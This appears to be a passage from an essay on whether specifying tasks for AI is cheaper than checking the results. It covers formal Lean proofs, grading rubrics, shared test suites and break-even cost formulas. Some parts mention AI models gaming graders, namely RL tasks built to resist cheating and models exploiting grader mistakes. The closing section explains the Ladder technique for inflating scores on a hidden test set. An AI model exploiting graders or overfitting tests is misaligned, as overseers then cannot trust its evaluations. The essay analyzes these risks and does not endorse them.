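The proof behind that statement runs to 257,771 lines in 592 files, in addition to Lean's general library, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an independent check of the result. The auditors rebuilt all of it, and two separate proof checkers accepted it. A reader doesn't need to look at any of those lines, because a tool called Comparator can confirm that a proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Similarly, for an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that someone who wants to check the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

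Those few lines still need careful reading. Maier points out that the programs in the Lean file can't divide, while the theorem in OpenAI's paper allows division. This makes little difference to the exponent, because mathematicians have known since 1973 how to remove divisions in most settings without changing it. But the paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each matrix size, and the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim, so saying that a computer has checked "the paper" slightly overstates what was verified.

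In Go Check Yourself, the auditors extended one of the paper's results to ordinary logic circuits, showing that every circuit of a certain kind that detects repeated items in a long list must exceed a certain size. A subtler danger is that such a statement is automatically true if the formal definition allows no such circuits, just as every program satisfies a contract with an impossible precondition. To rule this out, the auditors also constructed a working circuit for every list size from one upwards. They found that the definition allows no circuit for size zero, which is harmless because the theorem concerns long lists.

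Short statements also depend on definitions that other people have written. The matrix file can mention fields and polynomials without defining them because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already does. Contributors to Lean's own benchmark for AI systems are asked for problems they can state mostly with Mathlib's definitions, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup". Problems that need a hundred pages of new definitions are therefore unlikely to appear in the benchmark, which makes its statements look shorter than those of mathematics in general. A wrong definition in Mathlib would change what a theorem means without changing the text of its statement, although people have a good chance of noticing mistakes in heavily used definitions when other proofs break.

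Matrix multiplication is also an easy case because mathematicians agreed decades ago on how to define the exponent. Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, was harder. In autumn 2026 OpenAI submitted a Lean proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object, and a committee of five experts examined it. Lean could not check whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking this.

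In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Because the specification was too permissive, the committee had to formulate stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed.

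None of the five had been able to prove the theorem, but they could still see that its statement was too weak. Seeing this required a deep knowledge of what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, which very few people have.

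## Evidence from grading rubrics

The committee judging the Yang–Mills theorem needed rare knowledge but had only one result to examine. People grading answers to medical, legal or financial questions often need a new rubric for every question, although the expertise required is easier to find.

### How a rubric produces a score

Suppose a user who weighs 50 kg has a fever and asks how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) to take. A physician writes four criteria for this question, and a judge model marks each one as met or not met in two answers. The criteria below are invented but follow the format of HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations.

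| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a dose suitable for someone who weighs 50 kg | 5 | met | met |
| Warns that many cold remedies contain the same drug | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | met | met |
| Suggests exceeding the daily limit if the fever persists | −6 | not met | met |

Negative points are for harmful behavior, so an answer that meets the last criterion loses points. As Dhole (2026) describes the method in *RubricRAG*, the grader adds up the points of all the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total of the positive points. If criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points, and $m_i(y)$ is 1 when the judge decides that answer $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

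$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, m_i(y)}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}.$$

Answer A scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Answer B has everything the physician wanted but also gives dangerous advice, so it scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 6)/10 = 0.4. If the physician had deducted only 2 points, Answer B would have scored 0.8 and beaten Answer A, so the point values are as much a part of the specification as the criteria.

### What expert rubrics take to write

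For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria covering 5,000 conversations, or about ten criteria for each.

Writing a few general criteria and using them for every question would take far less work than writing criteria for each one. Dhole compared human-written rubrics at several levels of detail: five general qualities such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria that many questions share, and criteria specific to one question. Judge models were best at preferring a physician's answer to a deliberately poor one when they used the question-specific criteria. The general criteria were so permissive that the models often passed both answers, which produced a tie.

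The test is less clear-cut than it sounds. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) made poor answers by the same method and found that the physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time, even under the physicians' own question-specific rubrics. Either the physicians' answers often failed to meet criteria in their colleagues' rubrics, or the poor answers weren't poor enough.

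### RubricBench

If question-specific criteria work best, the obvious way to save labor is to have a model write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works, using 1,147 pairs of answers to questions about coding, science, safety and other subjects, with the better answer in each pair labeled. A team of nine expert annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no checks for each question without seeing the two answers. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts.

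Seven judge models then tried to pick the better answer. They were right 39% to 57% of the time without a rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% with the human rubrics. Switching from its own rubrics to the human ones raised each judge's accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points, or about 26 on average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can apply good criteria but struggle to write them, and further tests support this. Human graders who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model, so poor criteria mislead people too. Having the models write more rubrics for each question didn't help. But the judge Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

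One of the questions reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, so nobody can answer it. The human rubric requires the answer to point this out, avoid calculating from a guessed rate, and ask for the missing information. The model's rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right. A judge using that rubric rejects the answer that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3%.

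The size of the gap depends on how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for pairs that would fool a careless judge, such as ones where the worse answer is much longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. This explains why some judges did worse than chance, and the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

Part of the gap also concerns what the judges knew about the intent. On the safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer only 25% to 29% of the time with model-written rubrics, compared with about 90% with human ones. In one of these questions, a user asks for a graphic, fetishistic description of a real celebrity. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the model's rubric rewards the details the user asked for. The annotators knew that the answer was supposed to follow a safety policy, which the request doesn't mention. A model given the policy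 might have written a better rubric.

Judges still made some errors when they had good criteria. One question required a complete piece of replacement code. A judge noted that one answer did not meet this requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

### Learning the criteria from comparisons

Three months after RubricBench appeared, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) almost closed the gap in *Support Vector Rubrics* without using any human-written rubrics. They thought models write poor criteria because the models describe what a good answer looks like in general, when a useful criterion has to tell two similar answers apart.

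They started with 36,591 examples from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which each question comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A language model saw both answers and proposed criteria that the preferred one met better. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had a bank of about a thousand criteria. They then trained a small program to predict which criteria matter for a given question, using only the words of the question. To compare answers $a$ and $b$ to a question $x$, the method computes

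$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x) \, w_i \, z_i(x, a, b).$$

Here $z_i$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $i$, positive if answer $a$ does better and negative if answer $b$ does. The weight $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to this question. Answer $a$ wins if the total is positive.

Training then focused on examples where the total had the wrong sign or was close to zero. For each one, a model wrote another answer that looked plausible but was worse than the preferred one, and proposed new criteria to distinguish the two. (The name comes from support vector machines, a classification method in which the hardest cases determine the boundary between two classes.) After three rounds, the researchers stopped changing the bank of criteria. For a new question, the program selects six criteria before the judge sees any answers.

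On RubricBench, a single judge model scored 82.8% with the learned criteria, 83.1% with the human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. The learned criteria also worked for four other judges without retraining, and the average across all five judges was 80.6%.

So models can word useful criteria if they have enough examples of what people prefer, but those examples still come from people. HelpSteer3's title includes the term "human-annotated". Sun and colleagues write that they did not use human annotations, but they seem to mean the verdicts on individual criteria, which a model supplied. The people who made the dataset chose between finished answers instead of writing criteria. That is probably easier, but someone or something had to produce the answers first.

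The two kinds of rubric also get different pairs right, although their overall scores are nearly the same. Only the learned criteria favored the better answer on 152 pairs, and only the human rubrics did on 155. When one user asked for a revised self-introduction, the learned criteria scored a neat list of suggestions above the revised text. They rewarded clear structure, but none of them covered whether the answer did what the user asked. On safety, the learned criteria scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics.

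Surprisingly, the highest-ranked criterion alone was enough to reach 81.5%, while counting the top six equally gave only 64.3%. One criterion can be enough because the judge only has to choose the better of two answers. "Sticks to what the user asked for" may separate a concise email from a rambling one, but a concise email full of mistakes would also meet it. A score on RubricBench therefore doesn't show how well a rubric would work as a specification for one answer on its own.

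The benefit also nearly disappeared on three general collections of answer comparisons, where the judge averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 87.2% with the learned criteria. Its average fell to 78.5% when it used rubrics it had written itself.

### Rubrics that do harm

Kawabata and Sugawara (*C2*, April 2026) found that a poor rubric can be worse than none. They trained two small language models as judges and had models write five rubrics for each pair of answers. GPT-5 then rated the rubrics from 1 to 5. The table gives the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one poor rubric (rated 1 or 2).

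| Rubric given to the judge | Judge based on Tulu 3 | Judge based on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Poor rubrics lowered each judge's score by more than 10 points. Some drop was inevitable, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on whether they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so rubrics that favored the wrong answer were more likely to be rated poor. But the judges didn't have to follow the rubrics, and they often abandoned a correct verdict because the rubric favored the other answer.

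Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to classify each rubric as helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones. When nine out of ten rubrics were poor, the ordinary Qwen3 judge scored 52% and the trained one 70%. But a judge can reject a bad rubric only if it has information about good answers that the rubric leaves out. This protection is therefore weakest on questions the judge can't assess well without help, which is where people most need a rubric.

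The researchers also trained a model to write better rubrics. They inspected 80 rubrics from before this training and 80 from after it, without knowing which were which. The number that relied on vague criteria fell from 27 to 4, while the number that demanded things the question didn't require rose from 10 to 15. Training made the rubrics less permissive overall but slightly more likely to be too strict.

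### Improving an answer by following a rubric

A rubric can be good at spotting bad answers and still be a poor guide to improving them. Skalnes and colleagues tested both uses on 105 HealthBench questions. Three models wrote rubrics from the question alone. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its own answers as little as possible until they met every criterion in a generated rubric. If the generated rubric covers the same requirements as the physicians' rubric, the edited answer should also score better on the physicians' rubric.

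Of the three models' rubrics, only those by Claude Opus 5 produced a statistically significant gain, and it was small. The edited answers met 11% of the expert criteria they had previously missed, after subtracting any that the edits caused them to fail.

Making answers worse had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail every generated criterion, they also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. A likely reason is that answers tend to meet the basic criteria that both rubrics share, such as being relevant and safe, and to miss those found in only one. When the researchers edited answers to meet one missed generated criterion at a time, 82% to 87% of the edits did not change the result on any expert criterion.

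Editing answers to meet the generated rubrics did little for their scores on the physicians' rubrics, which is a concern for anyone who trains a model to score well on generated rubrics. But this doesn't show that the physicians' rubrics are better, because editing answers to meet the physicians' criteria also did little for their scores on the generated rubrics. Two physicians writing rubrics independently might disagree in the same way, and without knowing how much they would, it is hard to say how much of the failure to transfer is due to the models.

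### Facts and qualities

Some criteria state a fact the answer must contain, such as a company's revenue in a particular quarter. Others describe a quality, such as asking for missing information or avoiding jargon. The difference matters for the hidden-generation objection because someone who writes down the revenue has already answered that part of the question.

Skalnes and colleagues compare a general criterion, that a response include all relevant clinical facts, with a specific one, that it give acetaminophen dosage guidance for a weight of 50 kg. They point out that a judge needs to know all the clinical facts to apply the general one. But even the specific criterion doesn't state the dose, so the judge still has to know it. A criterion that gave the dose in milligrams would solve this problem, but it would also answer the user's question.

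*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated rubrics include that last step, using financial research questions for which experts had already written rubrics. It counted how many expert criteria each generated rubric matched in what they required, and how many of those it also matched in the expected value. The table shows the results for 50 questions from the BigFinanceBench benchmark.

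| How a model wrote the rubric | Same demand | Same demand and value |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined different scenarios and perspectives (Qworld) | 91.8% | 24.1% |
| Collected criteria from web pages (EvalAgent) | 89.9% | 24.2% |
| In a single attempt | 65.1% | 32.5% |
| Researched the answer first (FinAutoRubric) | 77.7% | 60.8% |

The first two methods identified about 90% of what the experts wanted an answer to cover, but matched the experts' values for only about a quarter of the criteria. If a rubric lists "the company's debt ratio" without giving the correct figure, an answer with the wrong ratio can pass unless the judge works out the right one.

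FinAutoRubric does better because it effectively carries out the task itself. A writer model searches for sources, runs calculations and produces a candidate answer with its evidence. A reviewer model from a different developer then reopens the sources and recalculates the values. The writer has up to an hour per question, and the reviewers have up to 50 minutes. When Lee and colleagues removed the reviews, the share of criteria with matching values fell from 60.8% to 41.9%. People contribute general guidance, screen a bank of 200 common financial tasks and step in when a run fails, but they don't write a rubric for each question.

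### A blind comparison in finance

Agreement with an expert rubric is a good measure only if the expert rubric is right. So Lee and colleagues showed three in-house analysts the expert rubric and the generated one for each of 45 questions, without saying which was which, and asked which they would rather grade with. The analysts chose the generated rubric in 107 of the 135 judgments and the expert rubric in 21, and called the other 7 a tie.

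All three analysts preferred the generated rubrics overall by a wide margin, but two details weaken this result a little. The two kinds of rubric used different point systems, so an analyst could tell them apart without knowing which came from an expert. The preference was also much less consistent on some benchmarks. On BigFinanceBench, one analyst chose each kind six times and called three ties.

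Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained factual errors. One listed revenue as falling in two of Intel's divisions in 2024, when it had grown in both. Another gave Tesla's third-quarter car sales as the fourth-quarter figure. A grader using either rubric would mark a correct answer wrong. Checking every value against its source makes such mistakes less likely, and a machine is well suited to this tedious work.

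The analysts also disagreed about what a rubric should reward. One wanted points for each step of a calculation, so that a single mistake would not lose the credit for the other steps. Another objected that an answer could then stop halfway and earn half the points without being useful to the user. Someone has to decide whether the score should measure progress or usefulness. Research into a company's accounts can't settle that, and the right choice may differ between institutions.

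### Does the rubric already contain the answer?

A rubric writer who has seen good answers can copy facts from them into the criteria, so the rubric contains part of the answer without the writer having had to find it. A writer who starts from the question, without seeing any answers, still has to find the facts. FinAutoRubric's writer, for example, sees neither a reference answer nor the answers it will grade.

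The bank that Sun and colleagues built from finished answers contains some criteria that fit only one problem and others that apply to many. One criterion requires the answer to give the probability of hitting exactly two shots as $6p^2(1-p)^2$, which is the solution to a problem about four shots and is useless for nearly every other question. On RubricBench, the program selected the bank's 27 science criteria only twice in total, but selected the 33 safety criteria thousands of times. Many of the safety criteria describe qualities that are relevant to many questions, such as whether a refusal is clear.

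Criteria about qualities usually leave most of the answer open, and RubricBench's annotators wrote useful ones without seeing the answers they would judge. They may have worked out some of the science answers themselves, in which case part of the benefit of their rubrics came from solving the problems. But seeing which quality matters can take insight, and sometimes that insight is most of the answer. For example, someone who writes "asks for the interest rate" as a criterion for the savings question has almost written the ideal reply.

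Another RubricBench question asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into the format used by MongoDB, a different database, and handles "all the cases". The human rubric requires the answer to say that covering every case is unrealistic, state which cases it covers, and provide code for them. The model's rubric omits this and instead requires particular programming tools. Recognizing that the request is unrealistic takes knowledge of both databases, but a person who has written that criterion would still have to write the whole converter.

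## When one specification serves many outputs

A rubric for one question about converting SQL queries may only ever grade one answer, while a collection of HTML tests that programmers began in 2006 is still checking new software that reads web pages. Both took effort to write, but the effort spent on the HTML tests is spread over many more outputs. This *amortization* is the main reply to the claim that specifying a task takes as much work as solving it.

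### The break-even number

Suppose that writing a specification takes $S$ hours and each automatic check takes $v$. Without the specification, a person would have to judge each output directly, which takes $h$. The specification will also give some wrong verdicts that the person would have avoided, so let $e$ be the expected extra loss per output from those, again in hours. For $n$ outputs, judging directly takes $nh$ hours and using the specification takes $S + n(v + e)$. The two are equal when

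$$n = \frac{S}{h - v - e},$$

and the specification saves work on every output after that.

For example, suppose $S$ is 40 hours, about the time each task in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark took to prepare. Suppose also that a person needs half an hour to judge an output, while the automatic check takes 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. If the check gives one extra wrong verdict per hundred outputs, and each takes nine hours to fix, then $e$ is 0.09 hours per output. The specification breaks even after 40 / (0.5 − 0.01 − 0.09) = 100 outputs.

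Halving the time it takes to write the specification would halve the break-even number. Errors instead reduce the saving on every output. If $e$ rises from 0.09 to 0.29, the break-even number doubles to 200, and at 0.44 it is 800. At 0.49 there is no saving left, because an automatic check takes as much time as a person's judgment once its errors are counted. From there on, no amount of reuse recovers the time spent writing the specification, and using it would save nothing even if someone else had already written it.

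Requirements also change. O'Reilly points out that a specification needs updating when a bug fix leads to a new test, when users clarify what they want, and when developers come to understand the system's goals better. If this happens after every $m$ outputs and each revision takes $U$ hours, upkeep adds $U/m$ to the cost of each output:

$$n = \frac{S}{h - v - e - U/m}.$$

The specification in the example breaks even after 200 outputs instead of 100 if it needs an eight-hour revision after every 40 outputs, and it never breaks even if it needs one after every 20.

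The formula assumes that a person could judge the outputs directly. Nobody can judge a million lines of code in half an hour, so $h$ becomes very large and almost any specification seems to save time immediately. But $e$ also becomes hard to estimate, because nobody can check a sample of the verdicts.

The formula doesn't include the work of solving the task, so the claim that specifying takes about as much work as solving is a serious objection only when $n$ is small.

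### Many attempts at one task

AlphaEvolve scores one candidate after another for a single problem, such as the hexagon puzzle. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares this to "overfitting", which is normally a fault in machine learning but is harmless here because nobody needs the method to work on other problems. The specification is a few lines long, so it almost immediately saves more work than it took to write, even though people keep only the best candidate.

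Reinforcement learning also produces many attempts at each task, and a grader has to score all of them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts per training run and five runs per task, so one grader scores 320 attempts.

Companies now sell such tasks. Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training environments, the simulated settings where a model attempts its tasks. Most prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though an especially complex software task can occasionally cost $20,000. Over 320 attempts, a $2,000 task costs $6.25 per attempt. At $50 an hour, that would pay a person for seven and a half minutes of judging, which is not long to review a piece of software. The price includes the task's instructions as well as its grader, so the grader alone costs less.

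The computing is expensive too. Erdil and colleagues estimate that it costs $480 per training run and $2,400 over the task's life, assuming $15 per million tokens and the half a million tokens per attempt that they forecast for 2026. With the 100,000 tokens per attempt that they considered typical in August 2025, the cost over the task's life falls to $480. They conclude that labs waste money if they train on cheap, uninformative tasks. Their company, Mechanize, builds training tasks, so it benefits if labs agree.

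Still, the break-even formula supports their general point. When a specification checks $n$ outputs, spending more on it is worthwhile if the loss per output falls by more than the extra cost divided by $n$. For 320 attempts, an extra $1,000 pays if it reduces the loss from wrong verdicts by more than $3.13 per attempt. People in the industry do seem to spend their effort this way. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. (The formula treats $e$ as fixed, although a model that trains against a grader may learn to exploit its mistakes.)

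Training tasks also stop being useful once the model has learned them, which limits how long they can be reused. If every attempt at a task succeeds, or every attempt fails, there is no difference in outcome for the model to learn from. One interviewee suggested that a lab might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

Labs evidently find the expense worthwhile. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. That money buys a better model, but the grader for a training task can't check what the model later does for a customer. Someone who asks the model to fix a new bug benefits from those graders but still needs a way to tell whether the fix is right.

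### Many implementations of one standard

An HTML parser reads the text of a web page and works out its structure. In December 2006, Graham (2006), a developer of the parser html5lib, explained in *Test cases for parsing spec*, a mailing list post, why its tests should work with any parser: the more projects shared the tests, the more tests they would accumulate between them. A few days later, Hickson (2006), in *html5lib patch to use unittest*, announced the addition of about a hundred tests from Google. Van Kesteren (2010) reported that the collection had helped with the development of Validator.nu, whose code Firefox's new parser used.

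The collection now has about 9,200 tests, and AI agents are now among its heaviest users. The developer Emil Stenström spent a couple of months of his spare time directing agents to build JustHTML, a Python parser, and used the tests almost from the start (Willison (2025), in *JustHTML is a fascinating example of vibe engineering in action*). Willison then had an agent translate JustHTML into JavaScript, which took two initial prompts and a few short follow-ups. He bought a Christmas tree while the agent worked (Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*).

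Three larger projects followed in early 2026. The founder of the Ladybird browser used agents to translate the front end of its JavaScript engine, the part that reads a program and prepares it to run, from C++ into Rust (Kling, 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*). A researcher at Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch (Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). An engineering manager at Cloudflare rebuilt most of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites (Faulkner, *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*).

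| Project | Existing tests | Age of the tests | The AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML parser (Willison) | About 9,200 | 19 years | 4.5 hours, $29 |
| JavaScript engine front end (Kling) | 52,898, plus 12,461 of Ladybird's own | Over 15 years for the larger set | Two weeks, price not given |
| C compiler (Carlini) | Several suites, including GCC's "torture tests"; sizes not given | Not given | Two weeks, just under $20,000 |
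| Next.js replacement (Faulkner) | Thousands | Not given | Under a week, about $1,100 |

The last column leaves out the time spent writing the tests. Nobody seems to have recorded how long the HTML tests took to write, but at ten minutes each they would have taken over 1,500 hours. Willison's agent finished its parser in less than five. Even divided equally among five parsers, the time spent on the tests would be about 300 hours per parser.

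Someone deciding whether to build a sixth parser can ignore those hours, because other people have already put them in and checking the new parser takes very little work. But someone who wants to know whether AI can do equally well at a task without such a suite has to count those hours.

The larger set of JavaScript tests, test262, shows how much upkeep a good suite needs. Ecma International (2016), which publishes the JavaScript standard, says serious work on it began in the summer of 2010, using tests from Google and Microsoft. From early 2015, Google and the company Bocoup spent eighteen months improving it. Ecma International's *Test262* gives more than 29,272 test files in October 2017, and *Test262 Helps Advance JavaScript Proposals to Standardization* (Thompson, 2019) gives 36,103 tests in April 2019. If these counts are comparable with Kling's, the suite has grown by more than 200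 tests a month since 2017. Much of that growth comes from new language features, so an unmaintained suite would gradually stop covering the standard.

These tests were also useful before agents came along. Bocoup's *Advancing the Open Web through Test262* reports that the eighteen months of work led to hundreds of bug reports for two existing JavaScript engines. Other suites turn out to have uses that nobody planned. In October 2026 Drew Breunig had Claude Opus 5.5 reproduce the processor of a Nintendo games console inside the weights of a language model. Willison reports that the model apparently found and used a 15-year-old test suite for that processor.

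The table could still overstate how much the tests contributed. Willison's and Kling's agents were translating programs that already worked, and Faulkner's sometimes consulted the code of Next.js itself. Because these agents had existing code to work from as well as tests to pass, the low cost of their work doesn't show what a test suite can do alone. Carlini's project is better evidence because its agents had no internet access and no compiler code to translate.

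Carlini, the project's author, also says the most about the work of checking. He writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the environment around the agents. He had to find good test suites, write scripts that built real programs with the new compiler, and add tests when he saw the agents making mistakes. He considers a nearly perfect verifier essential because otherwise the agents will "solve the wrong problem".

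Tests alone were not enough when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it was a single huge task, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as a test oracle. His script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in the new compiler's files, and the agents could narrow it down further.

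The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. It also couldn't compile every project. Anyone who wanted a compiler for everyday use would therefore need a stricter standard than the one it passed.

### When an old program is the specification

Using an existing program as the oracle removes most of the work of writing expected results. Epoch AI built the MirrorCode benchmark on this idea, with METR's help. The AI has to recreate a program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly (The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The 22 programs Epoch AI has released provide 132 tasks, because an AI can be asked to write each one in any of six languages.

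This only helps someone who wants what the old program already does. If the original has a bug, a new program that handles that case correctly will fail an exact comparison. People translating a program may want that strictness, at least at first. Kling required the Rust version of Ladybird's code to produce output byte-for-byte identical to the C++ version's, and left improvements for later.

### Many versions of one program

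Most software teams reuse their tests on successive versions of the same program. The developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, run theirs on every change to the code. In May 2026 these tests made a much bigger change possible. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. (Anthropic owns Bun and made the model that did most of the work.)

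Bun's test suite contained 60,624 tests on one operating system, and they made 1.39 million checks. Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript, which Bun runs, rather than in Zig, so it worked on the new version as well as the old. The tests had run on 135 builds before Sumner accepted the change, and he confirmed that none had been skipped or deleted.

The new version passed everything but is known to have broken 19 things that worked before. For example, the old version ignored a stray byte at the end of some text files, and the new one crashed. Nineteen is not many for a change of about a million lines, and Sumner counts 128 older bugs that the new release fixes. But none of the 60,624 tests caught these regressions, even though the suite had been used to check Bun for years.

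Anthropic had more trouble when it translated its Messages API, which customers' software uses to reach Claude, into Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. But customers of a live service often rely on quirks that its tests don't cover, and Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) says that in such systems, "generating the work is easier than verifying it". The company checked the new version against the existing one instead of trying to write down everything the service should do. Teams of agents then found and fixed the differences.

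That admission is more credible because Anthropic sells the agents. A test suite good enough for checking small changes may be too permissive for checking a complete replacement. A small change leaves most of the program's untested behavior the same, but a rewrite can change any of it, so the expected loss $e$ is higher.

### Many tasks on one foundation

People can also share part of a specification between different tasks. Mathematicians who state theorems in Lean do this when they rely on Mathlib's definitions. If a shared foundation costs $F$ and supports $k$ tasks, each of which needs a further standard costing $s$, then the specification for one task costs

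$$S = \frac{F}{k} + s.$$

Companies build replicas of websites to teach models to use the real ones. Each replica costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack, the workplace messaging service, at around $300,000. A replica only determines what happens when the model clicks or types, so it is not a specification by itself. But without it, the grader for a task like "find the cheapest two-bedroom listing" would have no listings to check the answer against.

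Barber and Denain say that one such environment might support hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 replica adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 replica adds $1,500. Sharing can make $F/k$ arbitrarily small, but it doesn't reduce $s$, because somebody still has to decide what counts as success for each task. A typical coding environment contains only one task. Setting up a copy of a software project is fairly cheap, so sharing it saves less.

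Vendors can spread the cost over customers as well. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same environment to other labs. Labs may pay part of that difference to keep the environment from their rivals, but the difference is about what one would expect if a vendor otherwise hoped to sell each environment several times.

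Tasks built on a shared foundation also share its faults. If a replica of a website has a bug, every task that depends on the faulty feature may reward the wrong behavior. One lab researcher complained that many companies have AI quickly produce a "buggy website which isn't useful", and that many worthless environments are on sale as a result.

### Specifications with only one use

In much ordinary work, a specification can't be reused in any of these ways. Factory's *What it takes for coding agents to complete large software tasks* contrasts a conformance suite, which can be written once and used for many implementations, with product work, where a team has to write a new comprehensive standard for each application. Factory sells coding agents, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this difficulty.

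A specification that will check only one output is worth writing only if it takes less time to write than it saves on that output. In the first example, the saving is 0.4 hours, so the specification has to take less than 24 minutes. Hardly anyone could do in that time what took FrontierCode's developers 40 hours, so a person with one patch to review is usually better off reviewing it directly.

Tests for a single software issue are a partial exception, because they stay in the project after the issue is closed and check the same behavior in later versions. This reuse can justify the effort of writing them. But it doesn't make it easier to decide whether the first patch resolves the issue, because the tests have to be written before they can help with that decision.

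Each HealthBench rubric is written for a single conversation. It can grade every new model's answer to that conversation, so the work of writing it is spread over many uses. A patient's new question would need new criteria, and a physician who knows enough to write them could probably judge the answer directly in less time.

Writing general criteria that serve every question would cost almost nothing per answer, but in Dhole's comparison such criteria were too permissive. If the resulting wrong verdicts cost more per answer than a physician's time, then $e$ is greater than $h - v$, and grading more answers increases the loss.

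## How repeated use weakens a specification

The break-even formula uses the same $e$, the expected loss from wrong verdicts, for the ten-thousandth output as for the first. That is reasonable if the producer of the outputs never sees the verdicts. But a producer that sees them and adjusts learns a little from each one about where the specification differs from the intent. Its later outputs are then more likely to be ones the specification gets wrong, so $e$ grows and each use saves less than the one before.

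### How long a fixed test set lasts

Researchers have worked out how fast repeated use weakens one simple kind of specification, a set of $n$ questions with hidden answers. A program is meant to do well on all questions of that kind. The hidden answers are correct, so the specification differs from this intent only because the $n$ questions are a sample. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, competitors upload lists of answers to such questions and see a score for each list.

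If a competitor had to prepare all $k$ lists before seeing any scores, even the luckiest list's score would typically exceed its true accuracy by an amount that grows only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. But real competitors are *adaptive*, meaning that they use earlier scores to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to exploit this that requires no knowledge of the subject. The competitor submits $k$ lists of random guesses to yes-or-no questions, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and builds a final list from the most common answer to each question among them. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages, so the final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

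The table shows roughly what to expect with 4,000 questions, the number Blum and Hardt used in their experiment. On new questions, every list in the table would be right half the time.

| Random lists submitted | Score of the luckiest list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

When submitters see full scores, the number of adaptive submissions a test set can support at a given level of distortion is roughly proportional to the number of questions it contains.

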